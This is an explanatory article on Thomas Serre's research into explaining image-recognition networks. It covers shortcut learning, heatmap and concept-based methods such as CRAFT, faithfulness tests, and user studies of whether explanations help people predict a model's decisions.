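# Thomas Serre on what explainability methods can and cannot deliver

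## Thomas Serre and the tools for explaining vision models

Thomas Serre is a neuroscientist and computer scientist at Brown University who studies how people and machines recognise what is in an image. Much of his group's work is in explainability, which tries to find out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. The group builds tools for explaining image-recognition networks and runs experiments in which members of the public try to learn from those tools.

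Serre began by studying the brain. According to his Brown University faculty profile, *Thomas R Serre*, he earned a master's degree in electrical engineering in France in 2000 and a doctorate in neuroscience at MIT in 2006. He is now a professor of both psychology and computer science at Brown and holds an International Chair at the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute. At MIT he worked on HMAX, an early layered model of object recognition that imitated the visual cortex. In a talk at MIT, *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, Serre (2025) described how neuroscience and computer vision have since diverged. The builders of the early models based the number of layers and connections on anatomy, while engineers today mostly tune their networks for accuracy on a task. A network can therefore match people's accuracy while using a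 different strategy, and Serre wants to know what that strategy is.

"We need to stop treating these models as black boxes," Serre says in *Explainable AI busts open black boxes*, an article from Brown's Carney Institute for Brain Science, which houses his group. He wants more scepticism when a model succeeds at something experts had thought very hard or impossible.

### How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

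An image classifier is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in the pixel values of an image and outputs a score for each of its categories. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the classifier, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes all those changes at once, then repeats the process with another batch, many thousands of times.

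Engineers choose the images, the labels, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but not the strategy the network learns. Nobody tells it that a dog has a muzzle, and it can learn any regularity in the pixels that lowers the error, whether or not a person would accept that regularity as evidence. A shortcut is a regularity that accompanies the correct label in the training images but has little to do with what the label means. A network that relies on a shortcut scores well until it is tested on images in which the shortcut no longer accompanies the correct label.

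Serre's group found a shortcut in a medical setting. Articles in *Nature* and *Nature Medicine* had reported that neural networks could identify a tumour's genetic mutation from ordinary microscope slides. Pathologists cannot do this by eye, so they send samples away for molecular analysis, which is slow and expensive. *Deceptive Learning in Histopathology* (2024), by Shahamatdar, Saeed-Vafa and colleagues, with Serre as senior author, tested the idea on lung cancer. According to the Carney Institute for Brain Science, the difficulty was devising a test that people could mark even though they could not pass it themselves. The team used a laser to cut small clusters of cells out of the tissue and ran a molecular analysis on each cluster to look for mutations in KRAS, a gene behind about a fifth of lung cancers. This gave them correct answers for small clusters of cells instead of whole slides.

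The model usually named the mutation correctly on ordinary slides but was often wrong on the clusters. In one case it correctly classed a whole slide as free of the KRAS mutation while marking some of the cells on it as mutated. The networks had picked up the tumour's histological subtype, a growth pattern that pathologists can see and that is correlated with the mutation but is not conclusive evidence of it. Accuracy on slides could not have revealed this shortcut, because the shortcut produced that accuracy. The decisive evidence came from the answer key. An explanation of the model's behaviour on ordinary slides could have raised the suspicion, but it would have been hard to confirm without an independent measurement.

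The problem does not seem to be limited to lung tissue. A University of Warwick study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer suggests that many models of this sort may depend on statistical shortcuts, according to ICT&health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* (2026).

### Four families of tools

In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) sort the field's tools into attribution, feature visualization, concept-based and circuit-based methods. Serre has co-authored papers in all four families. Each family is suited to different questions, and much confusion comes from expecting one to answer questions that call for another.

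Attribution methods are used to find where in an image the evidence for a decision lies. Each produces an attribution map, or heatmap, which is laid over the image to mark the pixels that most influence the output. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog on a sofa a "dog" score of 0.90. The occlusion method covers one corner of the photograph with a grey square, runs the classifier again and records the new score, then slides the square along and repeats. If covering the muzzle lowers the score to 0.40, the muzzle gets a value of 0.50 on the map. If covering a cushion lowers it to 0.88, the cushion gets 0.02.

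A gradient method uses calculus to find how fast the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. The simplest version, saliency, assigns pixel i the value |∂f/∂xᵢ|, where f is the dog score and xᵢ is the pixel's value. The procedure that computes weight changes during training can also compute this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. Occlusion needs a separate run for each position of the square, but it works on any model whose outputs the user can see, while a gradient method requires access to the model's internals. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) divides attribution methods along these lines, into perturbation-based and propagation-based ones. Maps of the two kinds can differ for the same photograph without either containing a mistake, because removing a muzzle is a different intervention from changing its brightness imperceptibly.

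Feature visualization aims to show what a given part of the network responds to in general, not just in one photograph. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and a program adjusts the pixels of an artificial image step by step to make one chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures can be strange, and *ConEx* (2026) criticizes them as abstract and hard to match to ideas people already have. In recent experiments, Serre's group has shown them next to real photographs that strongly excite the same unit.

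Concept-based methods try to identify what the network has detected in an image and how much each thing counted towards the decision. They search the network's internal activity over many images for recurring patterns, illustrate each pattern with example image patches, and estimate its contribution to the output. *Rethinking deep vision interpretability* describes one way to find the patterns, non-negative matrix factorization, in its account of a talk by Serre's former student Thomas Fel. This technique approximates a large table of activity values as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Because it can only add patterns together, they tend to behave like parts of a whole.

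Circuit analysis tries to explain how a network gets from pixels to an answer. It is the most ambitious of the four families of methods and takes the most effort to understand. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses "circuit" to mean a sparse portion of the network's computation that implements a specific behaviour. Researchers trace which early patterns feed which later ones, then check whether the behaviour survives when they remove everything else. Kim, Kim and colleagues, at Yonsei University, extracted about 6,600 features from all the layers of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together. They then traced how simple patterns give way to meaningful categories from layer to layer, and how the networks encode curves and positions.

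### Faithfulness and the deletion test

A heatmap can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and researchers usually measure it without involving people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) uses the most common measure, the deletion test.

To run the test, the researcher ranks an image's pixels by their value on the heatmap, blanks out the highest-ranked few per cent, runs the classifier again, and repeats this until the whole image is blank. The deletion score is the area under the curve that plots the classifier's score against the share of pixels removed. Suppose deleting the top tenth of pixels on one heatmap of the dog photograph cuts the dog score from 0.90 to 0.20, while doing the same with a second heatmap cuts it only to 0.80. The first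 map is more faithful at that point, even if a person would have found the second more convincing. A low deletion score is good, so Colin and colleagues subtract it from one so that higher numbers mean greater faithfulness.

The measure has known weaknesses. The deleted parts of the image have to be filled with something, and the choice of filling favours any attribution method that uses the same filling internally. The altered image is also unlike anything in the training set, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone. A variant called ROAR addresses this by retraining the classifier after each round of deletion, but the retrained network is not quite the one whose decisions needed explaining.

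Serre and his co-authors' more basic complaint is that the deletion test involves no people. A complete printout of a network's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use it. A simple story about the network might be easy to understand but false. They expect useful explanations to lie somewhere between these extremes, and the deletion test measures only faithfulness.

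### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Feature visualization, concept-based methods and circuit analysis all need something inside the network to examine. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that responds to some visual property. Single neurons, which each compute one number from their inputs, would be convenient to examine if every feature had its own neuron, but often a feature does not. The superposition hypothesis, as stated in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2026), is that single neurons may help represent several features, so that the network can represent more features than it has neurons.

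Imagine a layer with four neurons that stores each feature as the joint activity of two of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can store six features. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together represent "cat's ear", and neurons 1 and 3 represent "car wheel". Anyone who studies neuron 1 alone will find that it responds to both ears and wheels, which have nothing in common, and will struggle to say what it represents. Looking at neurons 2 and 3 as well resolves the confusion. However, some combinations of features look the same. If the features stored on pairs 1–2 and 3–4 occur together, all four neurons are equally active, and the same happens with pairs 1–3 and 2–4. A network can tolerate such overlaps as long as only a few of its features are present at any one time.

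A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to undo this packing. It rewrites the activity of a layer, a list of numbers a, as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary, a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where nearly all the weights z must be zero. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sums reproduce the original activity as closely as possible. In the toy case, a successful autoencoder would have six entries, one of which would be active for ears but not for wheels.

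Real dictionaries are much bigger. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained theirs on the patches of about 1.28 million photographs. For most of the networks they studied, each patch corresponds to 768 numbers and the dictionary has 7,680 entries, of which only 38 may be active at once. The method doesn't guarantee that its entries are the network's "true" features. Some may never become active, and a second training run from a different random start may produce a somewhat different dictionary, so the team checked for both problems, as well as the accuracy of the reconstruction. An extracted feature becomes a concept, in the sense that concept-based methods use, when researchers present it to people as a recognisable visual element, such as "dirt" or "saw blade".

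### What it means for a model to be aligned with people

In this literature, "alignment" means resemblance to human vision and has nothing to do with an AI system's goals. Colin and colleagues distinguish between kinds of resemblance that are easy to confuse.

Strategy alignment is the overlap between the image regions a model relies on and those people rely on. Researchers measure it by comparing the model's attribution map with a map of the regions people pick out as important. Serre's group collects these human maps through an online game called ClickMe.

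Similarity alignment concerns whether a model and people treat the same images as alike, regardless of where in the image the evidence lies. A network turns each image into a long list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the two images are to the network. Researchers can check whether these distances agree with people's choices, for instance about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Coarse-grained similarity covers how broad categories relate, such as whether a buffalo is closer to a spider or to grass. Fine-grained similarity covers visual detail within a category, such as how much two species of butterfly resemble each other. A model could match people on butterflies but place the buffalo nearer the grass, perhaps because buffalo are often photographed on grass. It could also rely on the same part of an image as a person does but encode something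 there that no person would notice.

### Four claims and where they come from

Serre's position on explainability consists of four claims, most of which come from joint work.

1. Attribution maps show where in an image a model finds its evidence, but not what it finds there. Serre and colleagues first put this forward in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a co-authored paper.
2. The right test of an explanation is whether it helps people understand the model, in the sense of being able to predict its decisions on new images. This comes from the same co-authored paper, which had 1,150 people attempt such predictions and which credits earlier researchers with the call to test explanations on their users.
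3. Concept-based explanations can supply part of the "what" that heatmaps leave out. The claim dates from 2023 and the paper that introduced CRAFT, a concept-extraction method, with Fel as first author and Serre as last.
4. Models closer to human vision should be more robust and easier to understand. The part about understanding goes back to Serre's own words in 2018.

On 25 May of that year, Serre announced on Twitter a network that his group had trained with human guidance, and wrote that its visual features were "more interpretable and more similar to those used by humans". He co-authored the paper describing the network, *Learning What and Where to Attend*, which appeared at a conference in 2019. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, call the link between human-like features and interpretability a common assumption in alignment research,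 and cite a 2022 paper from Serre's group as one of the sources for that assumption.

Serre explained the part about robustness in the 2025 MIT talk, calling it "aligned robustness". An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an image, often too slight for a person to see, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Serre wants networks that can be fooled only by large, visible changes to the parts of an object that people use to recognise it.

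## Do heatmaps help people predict what a model will do?

Most people in the field regard a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, as easy to interpret. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues suggest this is because someone who understands how it works can predict what it will do with an input they have never seen. They apply the same standard to every model, so a person understands a model if they can predict its output on new images, whether or not that output is correct. If a classifier calls every animal in the snow a wolf, someone who understands it will predict "wolf" for a husky in the snow.

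An explanation is then meant to make people better at such predictions, so it has to be true enough and simple enough to use. Whether people like it or find it convincing doesn't count.

### The experiment

Let f(x) be the model's output for image x, and ψ(x) a person's guess at that output. After the person has studied K example images, the usefulness of the explanations is

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

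The numerator is the probability that someone who studied the examples with explanations correctly predicts the model's output on a new image. The denominator is the same probability for someone who studied the same examples and the model's outputs without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of Utility-K against K. With the measurements taken here, it equals the mean accuracy of the group that saw explanations divided by that of the group that didn't.

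The team collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A practice round, a quiz on the instructions and trick questions screened out people who were not paying attention, leaving 723 across three scenarios. Each scenario had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different attribution method, and a seventh saw no explanations. The eighth, a control group, saw maps of what usually catches the eye in a picture, computed without using the classifier. If a coloured overlay helped just by making people look harder, this group would have improved too.

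Each participant completed three sessions. In each session, they studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images. The heatmaps appeared only during study, because otherwise a method that encoded the model's answer in the heatmap would have produced perfect scores without teaching anyone how the model works. Participants could look back at the five examples during the test, so they didn't have to memorize them.

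Two of the six methods, saliency and occlusion, were described earlier. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM weights the activity of the network's last convolutional layer by the gradient, which gives a coarse, blob-like map.

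### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first scenario used a husky-versus-wolf classifier that the team had deliberately biased to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the pictures shown, so a participant who just named the animal would have predicted its answer correctly only half the time. Participants without explanations averaged 61.6% over the three sessions. Those with Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5%, a Utility of 1.34 (82.5 / 61.6).

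In the second scenario, the classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. Overall shape doesn't distinguish the two, so participants had to notice veins or leaf margins. The best methods scored 1.13.

The third scenario was about understanding errors. The classifier was ResNet50, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The team chose kit foxes and red foxes because the network often confuses them, and it had again misclassified half the examples they showed. No method beat the baseline.

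| Explanation | Husky vs. wolf | Leaves | Kit fox vs. red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

*Utility scores; an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.*

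So heatmaps can help a good deal, and the results with uninformative maps suggest that the benefit doesn't come from extra attention. Which heatmap helps depends on the task, as saliency was among the worst methods for huskies but among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues think the size of the evidence matters, because saliency breaks a large patch of snow into scattered specks but can pick out a thin vein, while Grad-CAM's blobs mark snow well but blur veins.

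I would put less weight on the leaf result than on the husky one.

The leaf scenario did not separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of leaves. If the classifier was usually right, a participant who used the heatmaps to learn to tell the leaves apart would have predicted its answers well without learning how it worked.

### Why the maps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues looked for what set the foxes apart. The fox maps did not score distinctively badly for faithfulness on the deletion test, though poor faithfulness was the obvious explanation, since people can't learn to predict a model from a map that misrepresents it. Across all three scenarios, faithfulness had no positive relationship with utility and perhaps a slightly negative one. Two other automated measures were no better guides to utility.

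Next they considered complexity, which they estimated from how much JPEG compression could shrink each map. For huskies, simpler maps tended to be more useful, but the leaves showed no clear pattern, and the fox maps were no more complex than the rest.

The third candidate was the similarity of the highlighted regions. The team cut out the patches each method marked as most important and compared those from one class with those from the other using LPIPS, which approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The more alike the patches looked, the less useful the maps were. Similarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, and from 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes.

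The claim that heatmaps show "where" but not "what" comes from this. A patch of snow looks nothing like a patch of grass, so a participant who sees where the evidence is can also see what it is. But a kit fox's ear looks much like a red fox's ear. When a map highlights both, the participant has to guess whether the network responds to the ear's point, width or colour, and a more faithful map of the same ear would not show which.

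The reasoning is persuasive, but the evidence for it is a correlation that the team found after the experiment, and the failure it explains involves a single pair of classes. Integrated Gradients is an exception to the correlation. It scored 0.411 for similarity on the leaves, as high as any method scored on the foxes, and still helped people significantly, which counts against a fixed threshold beyond which heatmaps stop working. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit, and a score of 1.15 on the huskies was not statistically significant. The participants were laypeople, who may need the "what" explained more than experts do. A direct test would be to give people the missing information and measure whether their predictions improve. Serre's group later tried this with CRAFT.

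Mixed results like these are not unusual. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, found that heatmaps sometimes helped, more often had no detectable effect, and in a fair number of cases made performance worse. Heatmaps also led people to agree with an AI system when it was wrong.

### The case for faithfulness

Serre himself co-authored a defence of testing explanations without people, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021). He and his colleagues warn that an explanation can match human expectations and still be false, which could be disastrous if someone used it for a critical decision. They criticise plausibility tests such as the Pointing Game, which checks whether the hottest pixel on a map falls inside a box drawn around the object.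 A map that correctly showed that the husky classifier relies on snow would fail this test.

Utility is a better measure than plausibility because a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions, but it does so only if the test images expose the falsehood. If every wolf in the test stands in snow, a person who wrongly believes that the classifier looks at muzzles rather than the snow will still predict its output perfectly. A faithfulness test could catch that mistake. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient, which seems right.

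There is also a practical reason to keep automated measures, which Serre's own attribution methods illustrate. The method of Fel and colleagues addresses a weakness of occlusion. Suppose a network gives a photograph a "cat" score of 0.9 if it can see at least one eye and 0.1 if it can see neither. Covering either eye alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both eyes a value of zero. The Sobol method instead dims many regions at once, at random, and measures how much of the variation in the score depends on each region. Its total index for region i is

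Sᵀᵢ = E[Var(f(X) | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(f(X))

where X is the randomly masked image and X₋ᵢ is everything in it except region i. The index is the share of the variation that would remain, on average, if one fixed all the other regions. In the cat example, let each eye be visible half the time. The score is then 0.9 in three of the four equally likely cases and 0.1 in the fourth, a variance of 0.12. With the other eye visible, this eye makes no difference. With the other eye hidden, it moves the score between 0.9 and 0.1, a variance of 0.16. The average of 0 and 0.16 is 0.08, and 0.08 / 0.12 gives each eye an index of two thirds.

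The method divides an image into 121 regions and runs the network 3,936 times, about half as many as RISE, the leading method of its kind. On a ResNet50V2, it achieved a deletion score of 0.121, against 0.127 for RISE (lower is better). Occlusion scored 0.350, worse than deleting pixels at random (0.235), yet it was one of the three methods that significantly helped people with the huskies. The comparison is loose because the networks and images were different, but it shows that the two kinds of test can give very different results.

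In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, with Serre as senior author, tried to repair gradient maps, which are often speckled. They traced much of the speckle to max-pooling, a step in which a network keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Their method, FORGrad, filters the fine-grained noise out of the gradient. A program chooses how much to remove by trying a range of filter settings on 1,280 images and keeping the one that gives the most faithful maps. It would be impractical to run a new experiment on people for every setting, network and attribution method.

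On other images, FORGrad raised the faithfulness of SmoothGrad on a ResNet50 from 0.23 to 0.37. RISE scored 0.41 but took about 13 times as long. FORGrad hardly changed another automated measure, and Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right measures remains an open question. Their result shows that gradient maps can be made more faithful with little extra computation. They did not test whether the cleaner maps helped anyone predict the network, so in light of the utility study, the maps' usefulness to people remains unknown.

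Experts may get more out of a heatmap than the Mechanical Turk participants did. In 2022 Edward Spagnuolo, Peter Wilf and Serre published a study in the *American Journal of Botany* that used heatmaps to look for features that identify the families of modern and fossil leaves. When a heatmap highlights a leaf's edge, a palaeobotanist already knows what might be distinctive there and can propose which feature matters, although the proposal still needs checking against the model.

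### Is predicting a model the same as understanding it?

Serre has argued elsewhere that accurate prediction does not guarantee scientific understanding. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) makes this argument about large pretrained models of brain and behaviour data, including one that predicts the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and another, Centaur, that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Ptolemy's epicycles predicted the planets' movements accurately from a false theory. In some cases Centaur predicts choices accurately even without information about the task, by exploiting regularities in the sequence of earlier choices, which is not how people decide.

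This doesn't contradict the utility standard, because the two tests differ in who makes the prediction. A neural network that predicts brain activity can draw on vast amounts of data and millions of adjustable weights, so it may succeed without helping scientists understand the brain. Serre and Pavlick describe the danger as replacing one black box with another. In the utility study, a person makes the prediction after seeing at most 15 examples. They cannot score well by memorising, so they need a rule they can remember and apply to a new image. The study also credits an explanation only with how much better people predict with it than people who had no explanation.

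The difference doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people, like Ptolemy, can predict well from a false rule as long as nothing in the test contradicts it. The lung-cancer models, for example, had learned to recognise a tumour's growth pattern. Someone who knew each patient's molecular results, and believed that the models detected the KRAS mutation itself, would have predicted their answers on ordinary slides fairly well. Only the small clusters of cells would have exposed the error. Prediction is therefore better evidence of understanding when the test includes cases for which rival rules give different predictions. The husky and fox scenarios did this to some extent by including so many of the classifier's mistakes.

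Even then, a person might know that a classifier responds to snow without knowing how it computes the response. Knowing that it responds to snow is enough to decide whether to trust it with a photograph of a husky, but it doesn't provide the mechanistic account that Serre and Pavlick want from a model of the brain.

### From comparing methods to comparing models

The utility study compared explanation methods on the same model within each scenario. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, a September 2026 opinion paper, Colin and colleagues propose comparing models instead. They argue that the field has spent more than a decade building and comparing methods but has paid little attention to how interpretable its models are, or whether newer ones are more interpretable. Existing tools can compare what different models represent and compute. It is harder to find out whether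 people can understand a given model, and Colin and colleagues insist that this "can only be measured, not inferred". The people tested should be independent evaluators, on whom trust and certification depend, rather than experts who confirm what they already expect. The group had begun this work in May by comparing vision foundation models.

The utility results support the demand to measure usefulness directly, since none of the faithfulness scores predicted which heatmaps would help people. But if a method's usefulness depends on the task and the model, then differences found when comparing models with one method may partly reflect how well that method suits each model.

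In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks on chest X-rays to nearly equal performance and measured how much each one's heatmaps changed during the last phase of training. With an attribution method called LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777 between the earlier and later maps, against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was more stable than InceptionV3, 0.690 to 0.643. Stability is not the same as being understandable, but a ranking of models on either measure probably deserves more confidence if it stays the same when the method changes.

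Moshkovitz and colleagues also think the field produces too many methods. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 77% as proposing new methods and 56% as reporting tests of faithfulness, but only 11% as including user studies. They want researchers to start at an earlier step than Colin and colleagues do, by defining what an explanation is for. They also want researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute and test whether explanations help particular people with particular tasks. On this view, no single score could establish that one model is more interpretable than another, because a radiologist and a software engineer need different things from an explanation. Researchers could still compare models, provided they specify the task and the evaluators.

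*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) proposes grading methods in five tiers of trustworthiness. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations produced after the fact are often unreliable in the high-stakes settings where people most want them, so engineers should use models that are interpretable in themselves, such as small decision trees and scoring systems. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) likewise calls for predictions to be "transparent by construction".

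These models are often somewhat less accurate as a result. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer them where feasible but concede that nobody knows how to build many modern systems, including foundation models, this way. For those systems, Colin and colleagues offer the more modest option of finding out which available models people understand best.

Their insistence on measurement also applies to models that are interpretable by design. A decision tree with five branches would very likely pass a test of whether people can predict its output, but it is less clear that a concept bottleneck model would. *ConEx* describes such a model as routing its predictions through a layer of concepts meant to be recognisable to people. How well people can predict its output depends on whether they take those concepts to mean what the network has learned to detect.

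## Do concept-based explanations supply what heatmaps leave out?

A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. A conventional heatmap highlighted the middle of the picture, which showed where the evidence was but not why the model chose "shovel". CRAFT, the concept-extraction method that Serre's group presented in 2023, identified the two concepts that contributed most to the decision and marked where each appeared. The researchers called them "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway.

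In a 2023 Brown University interview, *New tool explains how AI 'sees' images*, Serre faults heatmaps for "failing to explain 'what' the model sees in those areas". He says the network should have recognised an astronaut's trousers, but "that image of pants was probably never seen during the training process". Serre also gives the example of the tench, a freshwater fish. The network's concepts for it include fins, heads and tails, but also the face of a white man, because many online photographs show anglers holding up their catch. CRAFT also ranks the concepts. The fish's torso carries about 60% of the weight, so the network is much more likely to answer "tench" for a torso than for an angler.

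### How CRAFT finds a concept

To find out what makes a network answer "chain saw", CRAFT starts with the images the network classifies as chain saws, including those it gets wrong. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) warn in *CRAFT* that using only correctly classified images could hide biases and failures. CRAFT cuts the images into crops and runs each crop through the network up to a chosen layer. This produces a table A with n rows, one per crop, and p columns, one per activity value at that layer.

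CRAFT then approximates this table by non-negative matrix factorization:

(U, W) = argmin ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Each column of W is a concept, a fixed pattern of activity across the p values. Each row of U lists how strongly each concept is present in one crop. In a toy layer with three activity values, "saw blade" might be the pattern (1, 2, 0) and "tree trunk" the pattern (0, 1, 3). A crop with activity (2, 5, 3) is then two parts blade and one part trunk. Because no number may be negative, the program can't represent a crop as a lot of blade minus some trunk, which would be hard to picture.

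For the real chain-saw class, the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. People name each concept by looking at the crops with the highest values for it and deciding what they have in common.

Some concepts can mix distinct visual elements, because all the images of a class tend towards the same pattern of activity near a network's output. To separate the elements, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the mixed concept is strongest and repeats the factorization on their activity in an earlier layer, where the elements may still be separate. This repetition is the "recursive" part of the method's full name, Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization.

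A concept can be obvious in the crops without affecting the answer, so CRAFT also measures importance. It uses the total Sobol index, which the group had earlier applied to regions of an image. The program multiplies the strength of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the altered activity through the rest of the network, h, and records how the score varies:

Sᵀᵢ = E[Var(h((U ⊙ M)Wᵀ) | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(h((U ⊙ M)Wᵀ))

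M holds the random multipliers, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and M₋ᵢ is every multiplier except the one for concept i. The index means the same as it did for image regions, but now applies to concepts. Suppose the "shovel" score were three times the multiplier for "dirt" plus the multiplier for "sky". Variance scales with the square of each coefficient, so dirt would account for nine times as much of the variance as sky, giving indices of 0.9 and 0.1.

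The last step is to locate each concept in the image. A gradient heatmap depends on how a concept's strength would change if a pixel changed, but no simple formula gives that strength. A solver finds it as the u ≥ 0 that minimises ½‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖², where g(x) is the network's activity for image x. Implicit differentiation gives the derivative of u with respect to g(x) without retracing the solver's steps. It works out how much u must shift, when the activity changes slightly, to keep satisfying the equations that hold at the solution. Multiplying this derivative by the network's ordinary gradients gives a separate heatmap for each concept.

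### Did the concepts help people?

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the three scenarios of the utility study. They also tested a version without the concept heatmaps, and ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. Between 22 and 32 people saw each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Husky vs. wolf | Leaves | Kit fox vs. red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
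| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

*Utility scores; 1 means no better than having no explanation.*

For the huskies and wolves, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations predicted 94.5% of the classifier's answers, a large gain over the 82.5% with the best heatmaps. For the leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps is too small to mean much, especially since the heatmap and baseline figures come from the earlier study, whose participants were recruited at a different time.

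On the foxes, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations predicted 52% of the answers, barely better than chance, while people without explanations predicted 60%. The failure of heatmaps on the foxes had suggested that people needed the "what". Serre's group then supplied a "what", but it helped most with the huskies, where heatmaps already worked, and not at all with the foxes. On a personal website, Colin still describes the failure of the heatmaps as pointing to an intrinsic limitation of methods that show only "where". That may be true, but either the missing "what" was not the whole problem or CRAFT did not supply the right one.

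Nobody has established which, so any explanation is a guess. CRAFT presents a concept as a set of crops, and a crop of a kit fox's ear may be just as ambiguous as a heatmap over the ear. A description in words might be clearer. *CRAFT* (2022) acknowledges in its appendix that some concepts are hard to label and suggests using image-captioning methods to describe them.

CRAFT's poor result on the foxes may also be due to the choice of examples, half of which were misclassifications. CRAFT ranks concepts by their importance to a whole class, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) speculate in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the concepts that matter most for a class may not be the ones behind a particular mistake. The network's rule for telling the foxes apart may instead be too intricate to learn from 15 examples. Only 22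 people saw CRAFT's explanations of the foxes, so the score of 0.87 is imprecise, but that is weak grounds for thinking the explanations helped.

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested the recursion separately. Participants saw five crops from one class, four of which shared a concept, and had to find the one that didn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Thirty-six machine-learning experts chose correctly in 70.2% of trials with the original concepts and 74.8% with the sub-concepts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thirty-seven lay people scored 61.1% and 67.0%, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.043). The concepts are therefore fairly coherent, and recursion probably makes them slightly more so.

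### One framework for extraction and importance

CRAFT has several rivals, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that they all solve versions of the same problem. Each method approximates the activity table A as a product of two smaller tables, one holding the concepts and the other their strengths. The methods differ in what they allow:

- ACE's clustering assigns each crop to exactly one concept.
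- Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the concepts perpendicular to one another and permits negative values.
- Non-negative matrix factorization forbids negative values.
- A sparse autoencoder limits how many concepts can be active at once and uses a neural network to compute their strengths.

Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and treating the methods this way lets researchers compare them on the same measures. On a ResNet50, PCA reconstructed the activity most accurately, with a relative error of 0.54, but its concepts changed a lot when the researchers extracted them from different subsets of the images (it scored 0.38, where lower is more stable). Clustering was very stable, at 0.08, but less accurate, at 0.66. The researchers recommend non-negative matrix factorization as the best compromise because it came close to the better method on both measures, with an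 error of 0.57 and a stability score of 0.14.

Measuring a concept's importance then becomes attribution applied to concepts instead of pixels, and the deletion test can be used on concepts too. In a network's second-to-last layer, the score is a weighted sum of activity values. For that layer, Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all rank concepts in the best possible order for the deletion test. CRAFT's Sobol index isn't among these methods, probably because it measures how far a concept moves the score but ignores the direction, so a concept that greatly lowers the "shovel" score can rank as high as one that raises it.

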